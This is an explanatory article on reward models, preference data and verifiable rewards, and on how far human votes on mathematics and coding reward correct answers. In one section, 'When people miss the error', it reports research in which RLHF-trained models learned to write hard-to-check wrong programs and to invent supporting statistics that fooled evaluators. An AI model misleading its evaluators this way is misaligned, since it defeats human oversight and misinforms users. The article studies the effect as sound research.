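# Preference data and reward models for subjective conversations and for checkable tasks

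## What are preference data, reward models and checkable tasks?

Preference data are records of people's choices between answers to the same request. Companies train chat models, the language models behind assistants such as ChatGPT, partly on these records so that the models learn to write the kind of answer people pick. When a request has a right answer, as with a sum but not a poem, companies can also train the model on an automatic check of whether its answer is correct.

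A person comparing two answers to a mathematics question may pick the correct one, or may pick the one that reads better without working through either. Researchers who want to study or model taste therefore often remove mathematics and coding questions from their data. Whether they need to remove these questions, and what they lose by doing so, depends on how a person's choice is turned into a training signal.

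### From a choice to a score

Machine-learning researcher Nathan Lambert gives an example in *Lecture 2* of a course on training chat models. The prompt asks for one sentence on why the sky is blue. Response A explains that Rayleigh scattering by molecules in the air affects short blue wavelengths more than long ones. Response B attributes the colour to light interacting with "the atmosphere and stuff". An annotator picks A. The prompt, the two responses and the annotator's label form one preference pair.

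Collection methods differ in how much work annotators must do. Lambert's *Lecture 8* describes thumbs-up buttons, a five-point scale with a tie in the middle, and an eight-point scale with no tie, which forces a choice. Most developers then discard the strength of the preference and keep only which response won. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) had about 40 contractors rank four to nine responses to each prompt for *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the OpenAI paper behind the InstructGPT models. Each ranking yields between six pairs (for four responses) and 36 (for nine).

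A reward model turns such pairs into scores. Developers usually start from an existing language model and swap its last layer, which would output the next word, for a layer that outputs a single number once the model has processed the prompt and a response. Training then needs a rule that links two of these numbers to a choice. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. With s(A) and s(B) for the scores of the two responses, it sets

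P(A preferred to B) = exp(s(A)) / (exp(s(A)) + exp(s(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s(A) − s(B))))

The right-hand form is the logistic function of the difference between the scores. Suppose that, partway through training, the reward model gives the Rayleigh answer 1.2 and the vague one 0.2. The difference is 1, and 1 / (1 + exp(−1)) is about 0.73, so the predicted chance that an annotator prefers A is 73%. Scores of 101.2 and 100.2 would give the same 73%. Lambert points out in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that only differences count and adding a constant to every score changes no prediction, so a score means little on its own.

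The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the annotator's actual choice:

loss = −log P(preferred response over rejected response)

For the sky pair, the loss is −log 0.73, or about 0.31. If the annotator had picked B, the model would have given that choice only a 27% chance, and the loss would be 1.31. Training adjusts the model's parameters to lower the average loss over all pairs, which raises the preferred response's score relative to the other's. This effect is strongest on pairs where the current scores contradict the label.

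The formula assigns each response one strength, the same for every annotator, and counts any departure from that ranking as noise. This assumption seems harmless when comparing a careful explanation of the sky with a careless one, but it is a stronger assumption when comparing two poems, because annotators' tastes may differ.

### What the scores are for

A trained reward model can score responses that no annotator has seen. Developers use it mainly for reinforcement learning, a form of training in which rewards determine which of a model's actions become more likely. The chat model being trained, called the policy model, writes a response to a prompt, and the reward model scores it. The training algorithm then adjusts the policy model's parameters to make high-scoring responses more likely. The whole procedure, from human choices to updated chat model, is called reinforcement learning from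 human feedback (RLHF).

*WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a common algorithm, group relative policy optimisation, that takes the scores of several responses to one prompt, subtracts the group's mean from each score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. For example, scores of 0.7, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2 become roughly 1.4, −0.7, 0.4 and −1.2. Training then raises the probability of the first and third responses and lowers that of the other two. The scores have no fixed zero, but this doesn't matter because the algorithm compares responses only within the group.

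The reward model only approximates the judgments of the people whose choices it was trained on, and a policy model trained hard enough against it will drift towards responses that score well without being good. Ouyang and colleagues therefore subtracted from the reward a penalty that grows as the policy model's word probabilities move away from those of the model it started as. With this penalty, the method worked very well for its time. Their labelers preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters.

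Best-of-N selection is a simpler use of the same scores. The policy model writes N responses, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the highest-scoring one, here the response with 0.7. The policy model doesn't change, but each answer takes N responses' worth of computing. A developer can also collect the highest-scoring responses and train the policy model to imitate them, a method called rejection sampling.

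### Rewards that a program can compute

Some tasks don't need a reward model. Lambert's textbook gives the example of a prompt to add up all prime numbers below 20. The policy model works through the addition and puts its final answer in a marked box. A short program extracts the answer and compares it with the correct one, 77. The reward is 1 if they match and 0 otherwise. Such a program is called a verifier, and its output is a verifiable reward.

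Code needs a slightly different check, since many programs can solve the same problem. The verifier runs the submitted code on unit tests, which are inputs with known outputs. For a function that returns the nth Fibonacci number, 0 should give 0, 1 should give 1 and 10 should give 55. The reward is usually 1 if every test passes and 0 if any fails, though some developers give partial credit for the share of tests passed.

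This kind of verifier doesn't need annotators, and flattery or padding won't raise the score it gives. But it checks only what its test covers. A bare "77" in a box gets the same reward as a careful explanation that reaches the same answer. The Fibonacci solution in Lambert's example passes all three tests, but it recomputes the same values and would become impractically slow for large n, which might well matter to someone choosing between two correct programs.

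### Kinds of reward model

The model described so far outputs a single number and is called a scalar reward model. It takes little compute to run because it reads each response only once, but it gives no reason for its score. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) adds that replacing the last layer abandons the language model's original training task, writing text, and can make the scores less reliable on unfamiliar material.

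A generative reward model writes out its reasoning before it gives a score or verdict. Jia, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Writing-Zero*, built one at Alibaba for creative writing. Given a request and two responses, it writes principles suited to the request, then a critique of both responses, and finally a score between 0 and 10 for each. Creative writing has no answer key, so in training they checked the model's scores against human preferences. The reward was 1 when the response that people had preferred got the higher score and −1 when it got the lower one, with smaller rewards for narrow wins.

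An LLM judge needs no special training. A developer prompts a general language model to compare two responses, A and B, explain its comparison and end with a verdict of A, B or a tie. These judges are quick to set up but have biases. Jia and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet score pairs of written pieces, showing each pair in both orders. The piece shown first got the higher score about 60% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if order had no effect.

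Writers often group LLM judges and generative reward models together, but disagree about how well they perform. Lambert ranks them below trained scalar models on tests of reward models, while Pan and colleagues report that generative models do better on unfamiliar data. Lambert's ranking is based on work from 2024 and early 2025, and the methods have changed since then.

People also train reward models on correctness. An outcome reward model learns from single responses marked right or wrong, and estimates the probability that a response is correct. A developer can also pair a correct solution with an incorrect one, label the correct one as preferred, and train an ordinary Bradley-Terry model on such pairs. In a mixed dataset, these pairs look the same as pairs labeled by people.

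### Accuracy and AUC

A reward model's accuracy is the share of pairs not used in training for which it gives the preferred response the higher score. Random guessing would be 50% accurate. Ouyang and colleagues' reward models were 72.4% accurate in predicting the choices of labelers who had supplied training data, and 69.6% accurate for other labelers.

These figures are better than they look because people often disagree with each other. Two training labelers made the same choice only about 73% of the time. At that rate, a model that always knew the majority's choice would match an individual labeler between 73% and 84% of the time. It would be 73% if labelers split evenly on some pairs and were unanimous on the rest, and 84% if they disagreed equally often on every pair. An accuracy in the low seventies can therefore be close to the best possible on one dataset but mediocre on another.

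AUC, short for area under the curve, measures how well a score ranks preferred responses above rejected ones. It is the probability that a randomly drawn preferred response has a higher score than a randomly drawn rejected one, when responses from all prompts are pooled. Random scores give an AUC of about 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

Accuracy and AUC can differ. Suppose a reward model scores the preferred and rejected responses 1.2 and 0.2 on one prompt, and 3.0 and 2.0 on another. It ranks both pairs correctly, so its accuracy is 100%. But the preferred response with 1.2 scores below the rejected one with 2.0. That is one failure in four possible comparisons, so the AUC is 0.75. The Bradley-Terry loss doesn't prevent this because it only compares responses to the same prompt.

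### Checkable and subjective queries

A query is checkable if a standard that is the same for every user can show whether an answer is right or wrong. A query is subjective if several answers can serve it well, depending on taste, values or circumstances. These are the ends of a spectrum. Jia and colleagues place mathematics and coding at the checkable end, creative writing at the subjective end, and questions from many school and university subjects in the middle.

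Summing the primes below 20 is at the checkable end of the scale. Lambert's example from the subjective end is a short poem about an optimistic goldfish, which shows what a preference looks like when no answer is correct. A request to explain opportunity cost, the value of the best alternative one gives up in making a choice, falls in between. An answer that defines it as money already spent is wrong for everybody, but among the accurate answers, a student may want a worked example and an economist a single line. Lambert classes this request as subjective, though someone applying a stricter standard could defend the opposite decision. The sky question is similar, except that a program could check its one-sentence limit. Anyone who wants a purely subjective dataset has to choose a cutoff on the scale, and one scheme for doing so divides it into four levels.

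*User-centric Subjective Leaderboard by Customizable Reward Modeling* (2025) draws on 10,794 comparisons from LMArena, a website where visitors vote between two models' answers. The comparisons are all on subjective requests, either creative or real-world, that need no technical accuracy. About a fifth of the votes were ties, and some qualities helped a response in some comparisons but hurt it in others.

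Reward models also behave differently on subjective and checkable tasks. Wang and colleagues trained models of up to 72 billion parameters on about 15 million pairs built from votes on the question-and-answer site StackExchange. The largest models kept improving on test questions with known answers as the data grew. The researchers found no such trend on tests of subjective preference, which they attributed partly to a bias toward longer or richer answers in some of those tests.

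### How verifiable rewards took over part of the work

RLHF came first. Researchers developed it on simulated robots and Atari games, then applied it to summaries and, by 2022, to general instructions. Preferences suited general instructions because most requests had no correct answer to check against. Open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57% of the requests in the InstructGPT data, while classification and question answering made up about 18%. Training on correct answers also existed, but on a smaller scale. According to the introduction of the RLHF Book, the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" dates only from the fall of 2024, when Lambert and others used it for the open model Tülu 3. OpenAI's o1 and then DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, showed how far such training could raise scores in mathematics and coding, and the rest of the industry soon adopted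 it. Developers of these reasoning models still use a great deal of RLHF. Jia and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the mainstream choice for tasks no program can check was still a scalar Bradley-Terry model trained on people's preferences.

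## Do people prefer the correct answer on mathematics and coding questions?

Researchers who remove mathematics and coding questions from preference data worry that correctness may dominate people's choices on those questions and hide their other preferences. Correctness can decide a choice only if exactly one of the two responses is correct and the person choosing notices. When both conditions hold, people mostly pick the correct response. But two chat models often both get a mathematics question right, and when only one does, people can't always tell which.

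### How often the correct answer wins

Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Who Defines "Best"?*, tested whether people prefer correct answers using a public release of 135,634 votes on 53 models, cast by visitors to the website LMArena between April and July 2025. The release tags 8,035 prompts as mathematics, but many of these have no definite answer, so the researchers used OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to pick out the 2,773 that do. GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash each judged whether the two responses to a prompt were correct. The analysis covers only the 2,143 pairs on which their judgments matched.

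Both responses were correct in 67% of the pairs, exactly one was correct in 23%, and both were wrong in 10%. When exactly one was correct, voters chose it 74% of the time.

| Responses | Vote | Pairs per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly one correct | Correct response won | 170 |
| Exactly one correct | Correct response did not win | 60 |
| Both correct | One response won | 375 |
| Both correct | No winner | 295 |
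| Both wrong | Any vote | 100 |

The correct answer therefore beat a wrong one in about 17% of all pairs and failed to in about 6%. In the other 77%, correctness could not have decided the vote. The correct answer usually won when only one answer was correct, but such pairs make up less than a quarter of the data.

The 6% may include ties. LMArena visitors can declare a tie or mark both responses as bad, and they did so in 27.5% of votes across the whole release. Jung and colleagues don't state whether they included such votes when calculating their 74%. The wrong response won the remaining 26% if they excluded these votes, and less than that if they included them. For example, if 10% of the discordant pairs ended without a winner, the correct response won 74 of every 90 decided pairs, or 82%. The researchers did find votes for the wrong answer on problems with complex formulas and on calculations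 that need precision, such as discounts, taxes and square roots.

Pairs without a winner are of little use for training a Bradley-Terry model. Among pairs with a winner, the correct answer beat a wrong one in between 24% and 31%, depending on how many ties the unreported cells contain. In more than half of the pairs with a winner, both responses were correct. The training data for a reward model built from these mathematics votes would therefore contain more choices between two correct answers than choices of a correct answer over a wrong one.

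The 74% may also overstate how often voters prefer the correct answer. The analysis excludes 630 pairs, nearly a quarter of the total, because the two judges disagreed about correctness. Website visitors probably struggle with these pairs too, since two strong language models couldn't agree on them.

Jung and colleagues also report a Spearman correlation of 0.71 between correctness and human preference. This coefficient compares two rankings and equals 1 when they match exactly. The paper doesn't specify which data the researchers used to compute it, but they can't have used all 2,143 pairs. So many of those pairs have no difference in correctness that the coefficient would stay below 0.6, with or without the ties. The researchers may have used only the discordant pairs. Or they may have compared models, in which case the correlation means that models with more correct answers also tend to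 win more votes. The second reading is plausible because they use the same coefficient to compare rankings of models elsewhere in the paper.

If so, we can't infer from the 0.71 how often a voter picks the correct answer, because a model can rank high by winning slightly more than its share of many votes. Even the rankings don't match perfectly. MiniMax-M1, a Chinese open-weight model, came first in the mathematics votes, with 138 wins and 30 losses, but fourth in accuracy.

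### Choosing between two correct answers

When both responses were correct, voters still picked a winner 56% of the time. These votes can reveal a preference for short explanations or worked steps, but not for correctness. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method for describing what feedback data encode, including which preferences a dataset can measure.

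Some of these votes are probably arbitrary. The LMArena release contains over 1,000 prompts that are only a greeting, such as "hi there". Voters picked a winner 79% of the time on these prompts, even though the responses often barely differed. People comparing two correct mathematics answers picked a winner less often, 56% of the time.

The rest seem to depend on how the answer is explained. Jung and colleagues had GPT-5.2 tag each response for six traits, including conciseness, elaboration and step-by-step derivation. They measured the overlap within each pair by dividing the number of traits the two responses shared by the number that either one had. When voters picked a winner between two correct answers, the overlap averaged 0.3, compared with 0.5 for responses paired at random. These voters were therefore usually choosing between two different styles. It is less clear which style they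 preferred. Half of the winning responses were concise and 48% were elaborate, but these figures are hard to interpret without the same figures for the losing responses.

### Ratings and written reasons

LMArena's visitors don't explain their votes. NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets, collected from screened annotators who follow written guidelines, show more clearly what people think they are choosing.

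For one of these datasets, *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), about 1,000 annotators rated 21,362 responses from 0 to 4 on five qualities. Helpfulness ratings had a correlation of 0.94 with correctness, but only 0.50 with coherence and 0.06 with verbosity. In the original HelpSteer data, the correlation between helpfulness and correctness was 0.85. The researchers think it rose because models had improved, so that nearly every response was coherent and factual accuracy separated good responses from bad ones. Part of the rise may also come from combining three annotators' ratings per response, where HelpSteer used one, because averaging out individual quirks tends to strengthen a correlation.

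The annotators also chose between the two responses to each prompt. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025) found a correlation of 0.90 between these choices and the difference in the responses' helpfulness ratings. Together, the two results suggest that people prefer the response they rate as more helpful, and that they give the higher helpfulness rating to the one they believe is correct. Other considerations could also affect the choice, since the annotators consistently preferred one response in 45.5% of cases where both had the same helpfulness rating.

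These correlations overstate how much correctness decides choices. The same annotator gave both ratings and then made the choice, so a good or bad impression could carry over from one to the next. The correctness scale also covers completeness, so a response can lose points for skipping part of the request even if it contains no errors. The dataset is of little use for coding questions because the researchers removed prompts containing code, saying their annotators lacked the expertise. The most important limitation is that nobody compared the ratings with an answer key, so they only record what annotators believed to be correct.

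*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), a later dataset, does include code and science. Annotators needed a relevant degree to compare responses on science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM), and work experience in software engineering to compare code. They could search the internet to check facts but could not use language models. They explained each choice in a sentence or two, and the researchers counted how many of these explanations contained words associated with correctness.

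| Type of request | Reasons with a correctness word | Average length in characters |
|---|---|---|
| STEM | 62.4% | 223 |
| Code | 55.1% | 247 |
| General | 49.4% | 228 |
| Multilingual | 41.9% | 144 |
| All | 49.4% | 215 |

Words about correctness appear more often in the reasons given on checkable subjects. They are 13 percentage points more common for STEM requests than for general ones, and length can't explain the difference because the reasons are about equally long. The multilingual figure is probably low in large part because those reasons are short. Words associated with coherence, such as "clear" and "relevant", appeared in 49.5% of all reasons, just as often as words about correctness.

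Counting the reasons that contain correctness words is a crude measure, because the list includes "complete", "missing" and "information", which can refer to thoroughness as much as to correctness. The count also misses reasons that point out an error without using a listed word. An annotator who sees two correct answers has no need to mention correctness, so the absence of these words from 38% of STEM reasons doesn't show that annotators ignored correctness.

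The annotators were also following guidelines that told them to rank responses first by overall helpfulness, then by correctness and completeness, and then by clarity. In one example from the guidelines, a user asks who won the Euro 2024 football tournament. One response correctly names Spain but gives the wrong date and city for the final. The other gets the date and city right but names England. The guidelines say annotators should prefer the first because it correctly answers the user's question. The example also shows that an answer can be partly correct, which a right-or-wrong label leaves out.

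It is hard to know how different the choices would have been without such guidelines. Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, tested the effect of instructions on an LLM judge, GPT-4.1, with 500 mathematics and coding prompts. Replacing the usual judging criteria with ones that put accuracy first changed the outcome on 26.9% of prompts. But rerunning the judge with unchanged instructions changed about 20%, so the new criteria accounted for only 6.7 percentage points, and the overall score of the model under test hardly moved. People may respond to instructions differently from an LLM judge.

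In *Rethinking Human Preference Evaluation of LLM Rationales*, Li, Ganti and colleagues (2025) tried more directly to separate correctness from other qualities. They took 1,367 mathematics and logic questions from an earlier LMArena dataset and had language models score the responses on 12 qualities. They trained a statistical model to predict people's votes from these scores and calculated how much each quality contributed to the predictions. Correctness was among the strongest predictors, along with completeness and plausibility.

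An explanation is plausible here if it sounds right, whether or not it is. When GPT-4o did the scoring, plausibility predicted choices better than correctness did. The method can't fully separate the two, since most correct explanations also sound right. The responses also came from models as old as GPT-3.5. Still, the result fits the HelpSteer ratings. The impression of correctness predicts which response is chosen, and that impression depends partly on whether the response is correct and partly on how it is presented.

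### Votes on code that people can run

Code is harder to judge by reading than most text. A program may look fine and crash, or run without errors and do the wrong thing. For *BigCodeArena*, Zhuo, Jin and colleagues (2025) built a voting website that runs the code from both models and lets visitors try the results, for instance by clicking through two versions of a web page. Both results appear at the same moment, so a faster model gains no advantage. Over five months the site collected about 14,000 conversations, of which 4,731 had a usable vote, at least two turns and code that a visitor had run.

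To check the quality of the votes, the researchers gave 470 of these conversations to two programmers with more than five years' experience. The programmers ran all the code and voted without seeing the original result, with a limit of ten minutes per comparison. One agreed with 80.4% of the original votes and the other with 86.0%, and they agreed with each other 83.2% of the time. Ordinary voters who could run the code therefore agreed with the programmers about as often as the programmers agreed with each other.

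This is good evidence that the votes aren't careless, but it doesn't show that they favour correct code. When the experts and voters disagreed, it was often because both programs worked but handled input or displayed errors differently. Many of the tasks also had no single correct result. Web design (36.1%), games (16.0%), creative coding (8.0%) and diagrams (3.1%) together made up 63% of the prompts, and look and feel matter a great deal for such requests. Algorithmic problem solving, the kind of coding best suited to unit tests, made up 22.8%.

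Model rankings also suggest that votes on code and tests of code measure different things. The ranking from the votes Zhuo and colleagues collected had a Spearman correlation of 0.43 with the ranking from BigCodeBench, an automatic benchmark that tests whether Python programs work. Its correlation with the ranking from LMArena's votes on coding questions was 0.68. Neither figure is precise, because the votes covered only ten models and BigCodeBench covers only Python.

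Correctness seems to sway LMArena voters in some kinds of coding work. None of the eight Claude models in the release analysed by Jung and colleagues made the overall top 20, but three reached the top five on data processing and analysis. The researchers used a language model to explain these wins, and its explanations consistently cited correctness and precision with structured data. These explanations are guesses at the voters' motives and are weaker evidence than the mathematics results.

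Seeing the program's output helped most of the language models tested predict the BigCodeArena votes, though a few got worse. Claude Sonnet 4 predicted 56.7% of the votes from the code alone and 62.3% when it also had the output and screenshots. The gains were largest for diagrams and games, where a screenshot can show faults such as a blank chart. They were smaller for problem solving, where a screenshot won't show, for example, that a sorting function fails on an empty list.

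People don't necessarily look for that kind of fault either. In 72% of the recorded sessions where visitors tried an interface on the site, they spent 30 seconds or less on it.

### When people miss the error

Experiments from 2023 and 2024 show how people miss wrong answers when judging responses. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) generated responses that varied in assertiveness and complexity, and asked annotators to mark the errors. Assertiveness distorted the annotators' error marking, and they preferred more assertive responses. Overall preference scores reflected many types of error but gave too little weight to factual mistakes and inconsistencies.

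*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured how often people accept wrong answers to programming problems and to questions about long passages of text. In the programming experiment, ten students with Python experience each had up to ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct. They could write and run their own tests, and they earned more money for correct decisions. Even so, they accepted 29.6% of the wrong programs.

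The students' testing habits help explain this. In a pilot study they wrote an average of 2.4 tests per program, all of them simple. Their verdicts had a correlation of 0.49 with whether the program was correct, but 0.59 with whether it passed the two easiest tests in the benchmark. Each problem had about 34 tests on average, so a program could pass the easy ones and still be far from correct.

The researchers then trained the model with reinforcement learning, using those two easiest tests as the reward in place of a human evaluator. The trained model solved hardly any more problems than before, but the students now accepted 47.9% of its wrong programs. Their overall error rate, which includes correct programs rejected and wrong programs accepted, rose from 31.3% to 45.7%. The students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests, so the increase wasn't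 due to less effort.

After training, the model wrote programs whose errors were harder to find. They had fewer helper functions and more tangled control flow, so the students relied on testing, and the wrong programs often passed every test the students wrote. In one case the trained model's program passed only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests, while the original model's program for the same problem passed 58.3%. The students approved the trained model's program but found the mistake in the original model's, because it was in a short, separate function.

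The other experiment used passages of about 5,000 tokens. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge a model's choice between two answers, with the passage in front of them. They accepted 41% to 47% of the wrong answers before the model's reinforcement learning and 65% to 70% afterwards. In one condition their overall error rate reached 58.5%, worse than the 50% expected from guessing. The model supported some of its answers with invented evidence. For one wrong answer about open-access publishing, it made up economic statistics, which the evaluator cited as a reason to agree.

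These models had about seven billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and the error rates won't carry over directly to newer models. The task also differed from voting. The evaluators saw one response at a time and judged whether it was correct, while a voter sees two responses and can tell that at least one is wrong if their answers differ. But voters have less reason to check which one is wrong. The evaluators had money at stake and a fixed period for checking, whereas visitors to a voting website are often anonymous and may spend only a minute on a comparison.

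The more recent LMArena results, which come from much stronger models, suggest that the warning helps but doesn't solve the problem, since the correct answer still failed to win about a quarter of the discordant pairs. In the older experiments, the remedy was to base the reward on a full check of correctness. When Wen and colleagues did this instead of using a reward that imitated human approval, their models gave more correct answers, and their wrong answers fooled people far less often.

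## What does a reward model learn when both kinds of data are mixed?

A reward model gives each response a single score, whether the request was for a sum or a poem. If its training data include both kinds of request, preferences based on correctness could distort what the model learns about the other qualities people like in a response. Some arithmetic shows how this could happen and how large the distortion might be.

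### How correctness can hide a preference for style

In this example, people like good formatting, and one response in each pair is better formatted than the other. In the Bradley-Terry model, response A's score minus response B's score equals the log-odds of choosing A, which is the natural logarithm of the chance of choosing A divided by the chance of choosing B. Better formatting adds 0.5 to the log-odds, an illustrative number like most others in this example. If the responses are otherwise equally good, people choose the better-formatted one 62.2% of the time, because 1 / (1 + exp(−0.5)) = 0.622.

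For discordant pairs, suppose that being correct adds 3 to the log-odds, so with equal formatting people would choose the correct response 95% of the time. Suppose also that the better-formatted response is correct in half the pairs. In that half, its log-odds are 0.5 + 3 = 3.5, and people choose it 97.1% of the time. In the other half, where it is wrong, its log-odds are 0.5 − 3 = −2.5, and people choose it 7.6% of the time.

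A reward model that can't distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones can fit only the average, 52.3%. This gives a formatting effect of ln(0.523 / 0.477), or about 0.09, less than a fifth of the true 0.5. People cared about formatting as much as before, but correctness almost determined most of their choices, so formatting seldom changed the outcome.

Correct answers won 74% of the time in LMArena's mathematics votes, which corresponds to a value of about 1.05, much lower than 3. At 1.05, people choose the better-formatted response 82.5% of the time when it is correct and 36.6% when it is wrong. The average is 59.5%, which gives an estimated formatting effect of 0.39. Only 23% of the pairs were discordant. In the rest, formatting has its full effect, and people choose the better-formatted response 62.2% of the time. Combining the two groups gives 0.23 × 59.5% + 0.77 × 62.2% = 61.6%,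 and an estimate of 0.47.

| Value of correctness | Discordant pairs | Better-formatted response chosen | Estimated formatting effect (true value 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100% | 52.3% | 0.09 |
| 3 | 23% | 60.0% | 0.40 |
| 1.05 | 100% | 59.5% | 0.39 |
| 1.05 | 23% | 61.6% | 0.47 |

Underestimating an effect doesn't necessarily make predictions wrong. Between two correct answers, a model that gives formatting a weight of 0.09 picks the same response as one that gives it 0.5. But a weak effect is harder to detect. Measuring an effect of 0.09 with the same relative precision as one of 0.5 takes about 27 times as many pairs, while measuring one of 0.47 takes only about a tenth more.

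The bias reverses if correct answers also tend to be better formatted, as they might if stronger models are better at both. Suppose the better-formatted response is the correct one in 70% of discordant pairs. At a correctness value of 3, people now choose the better-formatted response 0.7 × 97.1% + 0.3 × 7.6% = 70.2% of the time. The estimate for formatting rises to 0.86 because it now reflects choices that people made because of correctness. With the LMArena values, the estimate is 0.79 on discordant pairs alone and 0.56 when they make up 23% of the data. At a correctness value of 1.05, the two biases cancel when the better-formatted response is correct in just 56% of discordant pairs, and any higher share reverses the bias.

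Exaggerating an effect probably does more harm than shrinking it. A policy model trained on the exaggerated scores could raise its reward by adding headings and bold type to a poem, even if people liked formatted answers to mathematics questions for reasons that don't apply to poems.

Both biases depend on the reward model being unable to recognise correct answers. A model that could check every answer would attribute those choices to correctness and recover the 0.5. Real reward models recognise correct answers only some of the time, so the size and even the direction of the distortion have to be measured experimentally.

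### A benchmark with two halves

Many of those experiments use Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), a benchmark that tests reward models separately on human choices and on correctness. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, took the human half from Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena. In that half, 6,120 people made 16,038 comparisons of responses from 20 models, and ties are left out when accuracy is calculated. The half isn't purely subjective, since 2,564 of its prompts are about mathematics.

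The correctness half uses questions from five existing tests, covering general knowledge (MMLU-Pro), mathematics (MATH), graduate-level science (GPQA), Python programming (MBPP-Plus) and instructions that a program can check (IFEval). A chat model answered each question 32 times, and the test's verifier marked every answer. The researchers dropped questions that the model always or never got right, along with most of those where its success rate was below 10% or above 90%. From each remaining question they drew five pairs, each with one correct and one incorrect answer.

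Every pair in this half is therefore discordant, and the label always favours the correct response. Frick and colleagues justify this labelling by assuming that expert humans would always prefer a correct answer. By the calculation above, correctness has an unlimited value here, compared with about 1.05 in the LMArena votes.

The two halves favour different response lengths. A baseline that picks the longer response matched 59.8% of the human votes on the harder prompts, but picked the correct answer in only 46% of the correctness pairs and 31% of the Python pairs. A reward model trained on both kinds of choice would get conflicting evidence about length, and would have to distinguish between types of request to satisfy both. A model can still do well on both halves. Athene-RM-70B had the highest accuracy of the dedicated reward models on each, with 66.6% on the harder human prompts and 69%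 on correctness.

*Preference Proxy Evaluations*, by Frick, Li and colleagues, also tests which half better predicts the result of training. Nine reward models each chose among responses from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and the researchers trained a copy of that chat model on each set of choices. Visitors to the website then cast 12,190 votes on the results. Accuracy on the human half predicted these votes better than any of the correctness measures did. When the researchers adjusted the votes for style, the human half became slightly less predictive, while the correctness half didn't change. Nine reward models are too few to settle which half is the better guide, but the result is consistent with the human half partly measuring taste in style.

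### What more data and larger models improve

If a reward model can learn both kinds of preference from one source, it should predict both better as its size and training data grow. Wang and colleagues tested this by training their *WorldPM* models, which ranged from 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, on StackExchange votes. They measured the Bradley-Terry loss on 12 test sets, which they grouped as adversarial, objective or subjective.

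The three adversarial sets contain flawed responses that look good, such as a fluent answer with a factual error or a well-written one that is off topic. Loss on these sets fell steadily with more data at every model size.

Results on the six objective sets, which cover mathematics, code, knowledge and checkable instructions, depended on the size of the model. The 1.5-billion-parameter model didn't improve on any of them. The 7-billion-parameter model improved slightly on Python problems and instruction following, but got worse on graduate-level science and a harder coding test. Only the 72-billion-parameter model improved on all six. This agrees with the idea that a reward model must be able to recognise a correct answer before it can learn that people prefer one.

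The subjective datasets came from Chatbot Arena voters, HelpSteer2's annotators and GPT-4. On all three, loss levelled off early or rose as training continued, and the largest model did about as well as the 7-billion-parameter one. *Personalized RewardBench*, a 2026 benchmark of individual users' preferences, also found that larger reward models were not reliably better. A 20-billion-parameter model scored below a 7-billion-parameter model from the same family in all three subject areas.

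Wang and colleagues mainly attribute the flat results to style. On held-out forum pairs, an early version of the model was right 82% of the time when voters had preferred the longer answer, but only 57% of the time when they had preferred the shorter one. With further training, accuracy rose on the pairs where voters preferred the shorter answer and held steady on the others. The model's predictions also followed length more closely than the voters' choices did, but this gap shrank as models and datasets grew. Larger models thus favoured long answers less, which lowers their accuracy on test sets where the judges prefer long answers.

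To test the explanation, the researchers estimated how four style features affected the choices in each subjective set: the length of a response and its numbers of lists, headings and bold passages. When they included those effects in comparing reward models, the 72-billion-parameter model did better than the 7-billion-parameter one, except on GPT-4's choices. More training data still didn't help, and the researchers leave the reason open. Style can't explain the flat result for HelpSteer2 either, because the adjustment barely changed the losses there.

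Noise in people's choices may account for some of the rest. If people pick the more popular response 70% of the time on every pair, even a perfect model has an average loss of 0.61, compared with 0.69 for guessing. That leaves little room for improvement, and a small model may already have made most of that improvement. On questions with an answer key, a perfect model's loss would approach zero. Noise would explain why losses level off, but not why some rise.

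Training first on people's votes on forum answers still helped when the model was later trained on other preference data. Wang and colleagues trained the 72-billion-parameter model further on about 7,000 comparisons from HelpSteer2. Its style-adjusted accuracy on the human half of PPE was 66.7%, compared with 64.8% without the forum training. The gain was much larger on the mathematics part of the correctness half, where the forum training raised accuracy from 69.9% to 77.2%.

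### Votes on mathematics and answer keys for mathematics

An earlier experiment in *WorldPM* bears more directly on whether mathematics questions belong in the data. Before choosing StackExchange, Wang and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models on 800,000 pairs from each of several forums. They also trained one on StackExchange's mathematics board alone. The mathematics model predicted 62.9% of the human votes in PPE, and the model trained on StackExchange as a whole predicted 62.8%. On the correctness half, the mathematics model scored 62.0% and the other 62.1%. The model trained on Reddit, where discussion is mostly less technical, predicted only 55.1% of the human votes.

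This result would be unlikely if votes on mathematics answers recorded only correctness. Voters on the mathematics board probably often chose between two valid solutions and voted for the clearer or more complete one. Those preferences carry over to other requests, but only modestly. The prediction rate of 62.9% isn't far above the 59.8% that the baseline reached on PPE's harder prompts by picking the longer response.

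Training on answer keys gave a different result. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2025) found in *S2J* that generative reward models misjudge answers to between 14% and 37% of the problems they can solve themselves. In one example, the point (4, 7) lies on the graph of y = 3f(2x) + 1, and the task is to find a point that must lie on the graph of y = f(x) and add up its coordinates. Substituting x = 4 gives f(8) = 2, so the point is (8, 2) and the sum is 10. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved this correctly, but when it compared two responses, it praised the one that answered 4 and criticised the one that answered 10.

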